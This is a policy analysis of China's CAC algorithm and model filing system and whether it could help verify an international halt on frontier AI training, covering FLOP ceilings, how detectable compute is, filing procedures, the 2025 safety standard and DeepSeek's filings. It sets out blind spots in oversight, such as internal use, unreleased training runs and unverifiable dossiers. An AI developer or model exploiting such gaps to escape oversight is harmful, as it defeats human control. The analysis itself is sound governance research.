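# China's AI filing and approval system as a basis for a verified halt to frontier AI training

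## What a government must see to halt AI training

China's AI filing (备案, *bei'an*) system requires companies to report their algorithms and AI models to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened the system in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which pick the next video or news item for a user, and extended it in 2023 to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. By November 2025 it held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*).

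These filings cover services that reach the Chinese public. Researchers have drafted plans for an international halt to training the most powerful AI models, and the halt would have to include China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under an international halt, other governments would want to know whether China was complying, and the filing system is an obvious place to look.

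### What a halt would forbid

Current AI models consist of billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights in a training run, one long computation in which thousands of specialized chips adjust them using a huge body of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or a building can do each second. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time.

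A halt is a binding stop, for a time or until conditions are met, to training models above an agreed scale or capability. Scher and colleagues have a detailed proposal that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling is low enough to ban runs of a size that a Chinese company had already completed before the proposal.

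Proposals differ on how much computation a training run may use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025) acknowledge this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would prefer rules against dangerous AI itself but think current understanding is too poor to write them, so they settle for rules on large training runs, which can be checked.

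Much of this literature comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than people could well lead to human extinction. Readers who doubt this can still use the group's definitions, because a government that wanted a halt for another reason, such as fear of cyberattacks, would need to see the same things.

A halt targets training, even though the harm comes from using a model, because training takes far more hardware. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, after which a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

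A FLOP ceiling also becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today could be trained under a 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over two years, and at the fastest rate in about seven months. For this reason Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt must cover algorithms and data as well as computing, which is much harder to enforce. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight top-end chips to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

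### The traces a model leaves

A government can order a company to stop training without knowing anything about its machines, but it then cannot tell whether the company obeyed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that, at a minimum, authorities must know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. What officials can find varies considerably across the five stages a model passes through.

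**Buying the chips** leaves sales, customs and payment records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying particular owners. Smuggled chips may leave no formal record.

**Powering the data center** leaves physical signs. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs conspicuous cooling equipment, and it draws a lot of power steadily, day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses also draw steady power, and below about 10 megawatts (MW) a data center's cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels. One automated classifier of satellite images recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed every smaller one.

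**The training run** itself can be detected mainly from inside the data center, through the code, the logs and the network traffic between chips. From outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. People are the other source of evidence. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter at the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them, and whistleblowers among them could report a secret project.

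How much of this matters depends on the size of the site and the height of the ceiling. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed in a number format common in training. The times below assume that a cluster manages half that speed, and the judgments on visibility are Koopmanschap and Barten's.

| Chips (H100 or equal) | Power | Can satellites find the site? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
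|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No, it fits in a 12-meter container | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely, the cooling looks ordinary | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and hiding it is difficult | 6 hours | 8 months |

If the training ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, a government needs to worry only about sites that are hard to conceal. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is harder to enforce, because someone with a thousand chips could exceed it in about three weeks inside an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

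**Internal use** comes next and is the least visible stage. The developer has the weights and can use the model for its own research or for government work without telling anyone. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking websites and customer interfaces cannot reveal a deployment that has neither, or show how the developer trained the model.

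**Public release** leaves the most evidence, since anyone can try the product. The Chinese filings also come at this stage, after the training run is over.

### Six questions

To halt AI training, a government needs to answer six questions, and each of China's controls is more useful for some of them than for others.

1. **Who is the developer?** DeepSeek's name appeared in a list of filings that the CAC published in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous abroad.
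2. **Where is the computing?** A company with its office in Hangzhou may rent its chips in a data center two provinces away, and an inspector who visits the office will find desks.
3. **Is a run in progress?** A registered hall of 10,000 chips may serve a chatbot all week and train a successor over the weekend.
4. **What can the finished model do?** Testers might ask it to find a way into a bank's network. The FLOP count gives only a hint of whether it would succeed.
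5. **Can the state stop the work?** An official who orders the power cut to one hall has achieved little if the company can move the run to another.
6. **What evidence could an outsider check?** Foreign inspectors could stand in front of disconnected chips and confirm that they are off, which Barnett mentions as a last resort when nobody trusts subtler monitoring.

The sixth question differs because Beijing could have perfect answers to all the others and still not convince other governments. Barnett raises the case of a state that honestly tracks its own chips and must then persuade its rivals that none are missing. This is especially hard at military sites. Even if China truthfully said that a certain base held no AI chips, Washington would have little reason to rely on the statement unless it could inspect the base.

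Under the filing system, companies give the CAC detailed technical material and security assessments, but Pi and colleagues found that the public gets only a short summary of each entry, in Word documents that the regulator posts in batches. Sheehan and Du (2022) concluded in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, based on the registry's user manual and other reporting, that even regulators apparently did not get access to the underlying code.

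Foreign governments can gather some evidence without Beijing's cooperation. They can photograph Chinese sites from orbit, but they need permission or a covert flight to photograph them from the air, and the power company's help to read the meter. The evidence they can gather alone works best on the largest sites, and for the rest they would depend on records that Beijing controls. Opening those records could leak sensitive information, which Scher and colleagues list among the risks of their own plan. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

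### The Chinese agencies

No single office in Beijing would have all the information a halt requires. The CAC runs the filings, and its provincial offices pass generative AI cases up to it. The police, industry and market-regulation ministries issued the 2022 rules on algorithms with the CAC, according to the city of Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and telecommunications and issues telecom operating licenses. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body, steers large investments and energy policy. It also coordinates other ministries on the use of AI. For example, it led seven other bodies in a policy on AI in public tendering, according to *新法规目录* (2026), a catalogue of new rules from February 2026 by the law firm Han Kun Law Offices. The Ministry of Commerce handles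 trade and export controls, which since October 2026 have required companies that transfer listed AI technology abroad to register. The Ministry of Science and Technology directs research policy and has had a leading part in the rules on research ethics.

### A filing and a license

Chinese law distinguishes licenses, which a company needs before it may start an activity, from filings, which only require it to report the activity. Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law, quoted in Shen Kui's *解困行政审批改革的新路径* (2014), defines a license as an agency's permission, given on application and after lawful examination, to engage in a specific activity. Guangzhou's *广州市行政备案管理办法* (2010) describes a filing as the submission of materials about an activity, which the agency keeps on record for later checks. A driver, for example, needs a license before driving. A rule that shopkeepers must send the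 city their address within a month of opening would create a filing. A shopkeeper who forgot would have failed to report, but would still have been allowed to trade.

Wang Youhai's 2023 study of filings across Chinese administration, *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, distinguishes licenses from filings by the duties involved. A license lifts a general duty not to act, while a filing imposes a duty to inform and forbids nothing. Wang also shows how easily agencies blur the two. In what he calls license-type filings, such as the one for food exporters, officials examine the substance in advance, and a company that fails cannot do business. Wang regards these as licenses under another name and wants the state to abolish them or openly convert them into licenses. Guangzhou's rules prohibit the practice.

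The AI filings are part of this dispute. Pi and colleagues describe them as approval before market entry, because a company that does not complete the procedure may be unable to launch its product or may have to withdraw it. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, notes that the legal nature of algorithm filing remains contested and argues for treating it as a factual administrative act, usually defined as one that does not aim at any legal effect of its own. Wang rejects that view for filings in general, because the duty to file binds the company. The filing is formally a report, but in practice it can work as an approval requirement, though only for release to the public.

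A halt needs a prohibition that applies earlier, at the start of training. Scher and colleagues' scheme amounts to a flat ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and a license requirement for the band below it. If China extended its filing duty to training runs, and officials kept to the legal meaning of a filing, Beijing would gain a list of developers and their runs but would still need a separate rule to refuse any of them.

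## How algorithm filing and model filing work

A company that offers AI to the Chinese public may have to report to the CAC under three procedures. Algorithm filing (算法备案), introduced in 2022, uses an online form and covers algorithms that can influence public opinion. Model filing (生成式人工智能服务备案) takes longer and covers generative AI services, which officials test before the public can use them. Application registration (登记) is a lighter procedure for products that run on a model the CAC already has on file.

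According to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024), model filing is meant to let regulators see which AI services are on the market. All three procedures begin when someone wants to offer a service, so a company that trains a model and keeps it to itself has nothing to file.

### Algorithm filing

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the Communist Party's worry about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose each reader's stories and so weakened the party's control over what people read. The rules, which do not use the term "artificial intelligence", also let users switch recommendations off and protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

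Article 24 requires providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". The rules define neither phrase, but roughly, such a service can sway what many people think or get them to act together. Pi and colleagues found that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, wherever its developer is based. A provider must file within ten working days of launching the service, report later changes within ten working days, and cancel the entry within twenty working days of closing the service.

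According to Guangzhou's guide for companies, a company must register itself and have officials accept the registration before it can enter an algorithm. It uploads its business license, its legal representative's identity document and a signed letter of commitment. It must also name an employee responsible for the algorithm, whom the CAC can contact if something goes wrong, and prove that this person works there.

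The company then describes the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture, logic and safeguards. Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual that companies must list every open-source and self-built dataset they used for training, with its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. A third part of the form covers how users reach the product's function, how many people use it each month and how the company protects minors.

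The main document is a security self-assessment report. The CAC supplies seven templates for it, which Pi and colleagues list by type of algorithm: personalized recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking, scheduling, and two for generative AI. A company that ranks search results writes mostly about bias, manipulation and the user's freedom to choose, while one that generates text writes about national security, misinformation and harmful output.

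The rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, took effect on January 10, 2023. They extended the filing duty to software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, and to companies that provide "technical support", meaning that other companies' services run on their technology. Generative AI therefore has two filing templates, one for service providers and one for technical support. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its public app and website and as technical support for its products for business clients.

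Officials check these filings through the online system, and several of Bit Wise's sources regarded them as largely a formality. Still, companies can rarely use Article 24's ten-day grace period. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, so a mobile product may need its number before it has any users.

### Model filing

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, three months after the first public draft, and the measures took effect on August 15. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. On its own, Article 17 adds nothing to what providers of synthetic media already had to do.

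Officials nevertheless began to run a second, much more demanding procedure alongside the first. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for its face-to-face part, in which companies consult local officials and submit to testing. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and formal law-making might follow. The first results came in late August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Asian Legal Business reported that eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, had opened their models to the public.

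Suppose that a start-up in Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, has trained a chatbot and wants to release it. Under the Guangzhou guide, it begins by asking the provincial CAC office for a filing form. It then evaluates the model itself and prepares its papers. Bit Wise lists five attachments:

1. The security self-assessment report, which covers the company's own tests.
2. The model service agreement, which users accept.
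3. The data annotation rules, which instruct the people who label training examples.
4. The list of keywords that the service blocks.
5. The set of test questions that the company used for its evaluation.

The company also describes its training data and content moderation, and hands over its privacy policy and details of its programming interface (API), through which other software can use the model. Finally, it creates test accounts for the officials. Commercial chatbots usually combine a model with separate filters that screen questions and answers. Some of the test accounts go through the company's filters and others do not. By asking the same question through both kinds of account, an official can tell whether the model itself avoids forbidden content or only the filter catches it.

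Provincial officials read the papers and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, they tell the company what to change in the documents or the model. The start-up might then fine-tune the chatbot (train it a little further on selected examples) and submit it again. This can happen several times. Once the province is satisfied, it sends the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails this review has to start the filing over. One that passes receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list.

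Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Some said that provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said that the offices only forwarded paperwork to Beijing. Guangdong's written procedure includes provincial testing. The lawyers also disagreed about whether the company starts the process or waits for the CAC to ask. Some believed that the CAC had handed testing to outside agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. The lawyers did agree that the testers care most about politically and legally forbidden content.

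Estimates of how long filing takes are rough. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for model filing and two to five months or more for algorithm filing. Bit Wise's sources said the procedure changed within months and differed between companies, so an average would be a poor guide for any single applicant.

### The safety standard of 2025

Since November 1, 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set out what a generative AI service should achieve. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The letter T marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction states that it supports filing, registration and testing, and Pi and colleagues regard it as the de facto benchmark for model filing. State institutes and universities drafted it together with companies including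 Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies assessed against the standard helped write it.

The standard sorts the risks in training data and in a model's answers into 31 categories:

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
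| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counseling |

Companies build banks of questions around these categories. The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 categories, with at least 50 questions for each kind of political violation or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. The company must update it every month. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines a model's content as its direct output before any further processing, so a company cannot use its filter to reach 90 percent.

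The standard requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and is meant to prevent a model from scoring well by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly.

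The rules on training data use a similar sampling method. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. It checks again after collection. CSET's editors doubt that the state can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions often.

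None of the 31 categories these questions cover concerns a model's ability to break into computer networks, design weapons or carry out AI research. The nearest ones cover answers that promote terrorism or endanger national security. A model with very strong hacking skills could pass if it answered politely and within the political limits. But officials have hands-on access to the model before release, and they could learn much more about what it can do by using the same accounts to ask other questions.

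### Application registration

Many companies sell AI products without training a model. A travel agency, for example, might build a trip planner that sends each customer's question to DeepSeek's model and displays the reply. If the model already has a filing, the agency only needs to register its product with the local CAC office. The Guangzhou guide lists much the same documents as for model filing, except for the security assessment report. The agency receives a launch number (上线编号) instead of a filing number. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that registration takes two to three months.

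The product must then display the number and the name of the model it uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, repeats this duty. The registrations therefore link products to the models behind them. If Beijing ordered a developer to withdraw a model, officials could use these records to work out which other services would fail.

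### Registration or license

All three procedures are formally filings, which inform the state without asking its permission. Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about how they work in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

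Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan on model filing. Officials get access to a service before release, can ask for changes as often as they like, and can keep it offline in the meantime. The wording of official documents also supports Sheehan. The Guangzhou guide uses *shenpi* (审批), the ordinary Chinese term for administrative approval, for the provincial office's decision, even though the city's own rules on filings forbid officials to turn a filing into a disguised license. In December 2024 Iris Deng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC's Beijing branch had "approved" 105 models. Pi and colleagues write that a company without a filing risks fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible.

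A frequently cited episode from 2023 is weaker evidence. On July 31, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the licenses needed to operate in China, according to Han Kun Law Offices. But the only license the store named was one from the industry ministry, MIIT, and the generative AI measures had not yet taken effect. The removals show that Beijing can use app stores to enforce its rules, but they reveal little about the legal weight of a CAC filing.

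Zhang's reading fits the lighter procedures much better. Algorithm filing is mainly a check on paperwork, and Pi and colleagues describe application registration as record-keeping without prior approval of the substance. Most companies deal only with these procedures, so a lawyer with many small clients could accurately report that the CAC requires little more than registration.

It is harder to say how strict the approval is, because the CAC publishes the names of services that succeed but not of those that fail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, although some companies may repeat this process for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. The CAC had not necessarily turned down the rest, since academic institutes had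 built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also promised in August 2024 to streamline model filing and cut companies' costs. One of the lawyers said that the agency could not keep up with the number of filings and was considering a thorough review for high-risk models only. Officials can therefore refuse a release, but they also have orders to let products through quickly.

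### How many services have filed

The CAC announces running totals about every two months. The 2023 figure comes from *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from two MLex articles, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 totals come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the August totals from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026), and the October totals from the CAC's notice of November 20.

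| Date | Model filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New model filings sped up during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 48 for January and February, and the CAC counted 133 for September and October. Registrations grew even faster, from 330 in 2025 to 520 in the first ten months of 2026, while new model filings rose from 446 to 497. More companies are apparently building on existing models, as one would expect when a few good models are available to everyone.

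These are counts of services. They do not equal the number of models developed or the number of companies in the field, as ABC Color points out. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, model filing applies to companies that redevelop an existing model as well as those that build their own. The 1,245 services therefore include an unknown number of adapted models, which may have taken very little computing, so the total cannot be used to count the large training runs that have happened in China.

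The CAC now singles out some kinds of service in its announcements. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the CAC listed three new filings for generative AI that runs on a phone, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun. The notice of November 20 includes one service that imitates human companionship or conversation. A service may also have to go back to the CAC if its use changes. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI functions, had completed the filing for use on tablets and laptops.

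The list of algorithm filings is far longer, with 5,822 entries in November 2025, when the CAC had recorded fewer than 750 model filings. Pi and colleagues found that about 87 percent of the entries concern generative AI. Only some 740 concern older kinds of algorithm, such as those for recommendation and ranking, which have been on the list since 2022.

Most of the gap arises because algorithm filing covers much more of the generative AI business. Companies typically complete an algorithm filing first, and Bit Wise found that for many the process ends there. Suppliers of technology to other businesses account for a fifth of all entries. One product can also need several filings. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The search and ranking components need algorithm filings, and the generative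 component needs a model filing.

Some companies also have a financial reason to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each filed algorithm, which may draw in small companies that officials would otherwise miss.

About 76 percent of the organizations on the list have filed only one algorithm. Tencent has the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek has two. The number of filings depends on how many products a company offers, so it is a poor guide for a government looking for the largest training runs.

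### What officials see and what the public sees

The public version of an algorithm filing gives the name and category of the algorithm, the company, the product, its main purpose, the filing number and a short plain-language description. Sheehan and Du looked at the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Its description, which almost anyone could have guessed, is that the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, and multiplies the sum by an interaction coefficient.

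The CAC does not publish the rest of the dossier, including the training datasets and test accounts. Outsiders can still use the combined lists to see, for example, which companies are active, in which cities, and how fast the field is growing.

Pi and colleagues compared this arrangement with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. The British register had only about 80 records by 2025, and it covers the public sector, while the Chinese system is aimed at companies. But the British records are searchable and detailed. For example, the entry for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse describes the data behind the tool and names 46 risk factors.

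Nobody checks the British records, and nothing happens to a department that fails to file one. In their entry, the police promised an impact assessment before using the tool. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the public knew only from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold. In China a missing filing can keep a product off the market, but the evidence stays with the officials who made the decision. Neither register would let a foreign government confirm for itself that an entry is true.

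Pi and colleagues doubt that even Chinese officials can fully verify what companies send them. They worked from rules, manuals and published entries and could not observe the reviews, so this remains an open question. Sheehan and Du raised a similar concern in 2022, citing a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. The regulator has had several years to learn since then, but it has also had far more to review. It completed 133 model filings in September and October 2026, more than three per working day, and each one involves a central review of the documents and a technical evaluation.

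Some items in a filing are easier to check than others. Officials can check a chatbot's answers by using it, and two testers who ask the same questions should reach similar conclusions. A list of training datasets is much harder to check, because a company can leave one out and officials can seldom detect the omission from the finished model. A description of the model's architecture is also much harder to check if officials cannot examine the code, as seems to be the case with the algorithm registry.

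Models also change after the test. The company must report changes to the information it filed, and Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch. But the 2025 standard leaves it to the company to assess safety after a major update, so months after approving a chatbot, officials may know little about the version people are using.

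## What the filings leave out about training

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI services apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses generative AI without offering such a service falls outside them. In *企业AI备案了吗*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, Zhu and Lü (2026) advise companies to check this first when working out whether they have to file.

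The CAC's April 2023 draft covered scientific research and industrial uses, but the final text exempted them three months later (Pi 2024, *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*). Pi attributes the exemption to China's wish to promote research and innovation. The final text also turned binding duties on training data into guidelines.

### What the exemption covers

The exemption covers training itself. A company could rent 10,000 chips, train a model for three months and delete it, and the measures would never apply. If the company releases the model, the measures also cover how it was made. Article 4 requires providers to guard against discrimination when they select training data and design algorithms. Article 19 lets officials demand an account of the data sources, the labeling rules and how the algorithm works. But these powers concern a service that already exists, and they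 give officials no obvious ground for asking about a successor that the company is still training.

Internal use is also exempt. Zhu and Lü give the example of a question-answering tool that only a company's employees can use. Other laws still protect the personal data and trade secrets that employees type into such a tool, but they do not require the company to report the model. The same reasoning would exempt a laboratory that uses its most capable model only internally, to write code or design the next model.

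Military work and services sold only abroad also fall outside the system. *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the public filing records by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, attributes these exclusions to the system's purpose, which is to monitor how AI affects public discussion and social stability inside China. The developer of a model available only to customers in Brazil would therefore file nothing with the CAC, though since October 2026 it may have to register the transfer of listed technology with the commerce authorities.

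### What the forms cover

For models that do reach the Chinese public, officials could learn a lot about training from the filings if the forms had the right fields. The Guangzhou guide's list of materials for model filing includes training data but not chips, data centers or FLOP. However, the guide does not reproduce the filing form itself (上线备案表), which each company gets from its provincial CAC office, so the form might have a hardware field that the guide's summary omits.

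Pi and colleagues sort the contents of the algorithm filing templates under seven headings, including user rights, content diversity, model security and data security, and none of the seven is about computing. They describe model filing as capturing a model's "scope, scale, and controllability", but their examples are training data and safety measures rather than the model's size.

The 2025 safety standard contains much more detail, and nearly all of it concerns data. In CSET's translation, a company must:

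- keep records of the data it collects itself, and respect websites that forbid collection
- hold a contract for data it buys, and review the seller's assurances about where the data came from
- obtain users' permission before training on what they type
- draw on several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data
- train and examine the people who label examples, and have different people do the labeling and the review.

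Under the standard's short section on model training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. It must also audit its software for vulnerabilities and check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. The company does all of this itself. Neither this section nor the chapter on training data sets requirements for the amount of computing, the type of chip or the location.

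The drafting history gives little sign that officials wanted such a requirement. In CSET's translation of a 2024 draft, the overview lists the "software and hardware environment" as a source of risk, but the phrase probably referred to computer security, and the introduction to the final version omits it. A companion standard covers only the data used for pre-training (the main phase of training) and for later adjustments. CSET's translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, describes rules against dangerous content, disinformation and criticism of Communist Party rule.

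Peking University's departments register their AI projects, including those still in development, on a form that does cover hardware, the *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026). They enter the number and maker of the chips used for training. If they rent servers, they name the company, state whether it is foreign, private or state-owned, and give the location, down to the province for servers in China. They also declare whether they are pre-training a foundation model or adapting an existing one, when they expect to release it, and how much data they used.

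The university also asks for the CAC filing number of any model a project builds on, so it evidently had the filing system in mind and may have taken some of these fields from the CAC's own form. If it did, the CAC already knows roughly where the computing is, at least for models whose developers are ready to release them.

Even these fields would not reveal whether a run had exceeded a FLOP ceiling. There are two common ways to estimate the size of a run. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran, but the university's form has no field for the model of chip or the length of the run. The other uses the amount of training data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights:

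FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The form records the number of training tokens but not the number of parameters. If a project reports 10 trillion tokens, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above it. If the form also had fields for the chip model, the training duration and the number of parameters, an official could estimate the total once from the tokens and parameters and again from the chips and training time, then question any company whose two estimates differed widely.

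### What 6,000 records show

Qian studied more than 6,000 public records from two of the CAC's datasets, up to November 2025. One dataset covers generative AI services, including products built on someone else's model, and the other covers deep synthesis algorithms. Qian left out the older filings for recommendation algorithms.

The records show fairly well who developed each model, which is the first of the six questions. Private companies, including Alibaba, the education company TAL and Tesla, have filed most of the models since 2023. Among state-owned companies, the IT group Inspur has filed seven, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and government offices also file models.

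The records are much less useful for identifying the developers that matter for a halt. The dataset that includes DeepSeek also includes CivilGPT, a civil engineering model filed by Tongji University's College of Civil Engineering. Qian's category of developed models covers both models trained from scratch and models that a company made by fine-tuning an open-source one, although training from scratch may take thousands of times more computing.

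The company on an entry may not have trained any model. Pi points out that the 2023 measures use "provider" both for a company that builds a foundation model and for one that puts another company's model into an app. The second company may be unable to answer questions about training because it had no part in it. Zhu and Lü add that a company usually needs its own model filing if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its servers and offers it to the public under its own name. An official who follows up on that filing would reach the host, which may know only what the developer's technical report says about the original training run.

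Entries also name model families but not versions. Qian lists ten versions that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, and finds only three names for them in the public records: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The CAC intended deep synthesis filings to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. Companies must report changes to their filed information, so the CAC may hold notices of new versions that it never published.

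Entries also appear late, typically about three months after the event they record, because a developer must finish a model before submitting it and the review then takes two to five months, according to Qian. For example, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many companies rushed to use it or compete with it. Products built on existing models surged in the records about three months later, and newly developed models about six months later.

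A company could start and finish a training run of R1's estimated size, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the CAC was still reviewing its previous model. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips at half speed would complete the run in around 18 days.

### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek is a useful test because its filings and its releases are both known, at least in outline. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes how the company's rise in early 2025 surprised investors and policymakers abroad, and recommends registration data for understanding Chinese AI better. The timeline below compares DeepSeek's filings, as reported by Pi and colleagues and by Qian, with its releases.

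| Date | DeepSeek's releases | What the public filings showed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Earlier models | First algorithm filing |
| December 2024 | V3 | No entry for V3 |
| January 2025 | R1 | No entry for R1 |
| Rest of 2025 | V3.1 and V3.2 | A single "DeepSeek" family in the records; a second algorithm filing at some point before the end of November |
| 2026 | V4 | Later than the records in either study |

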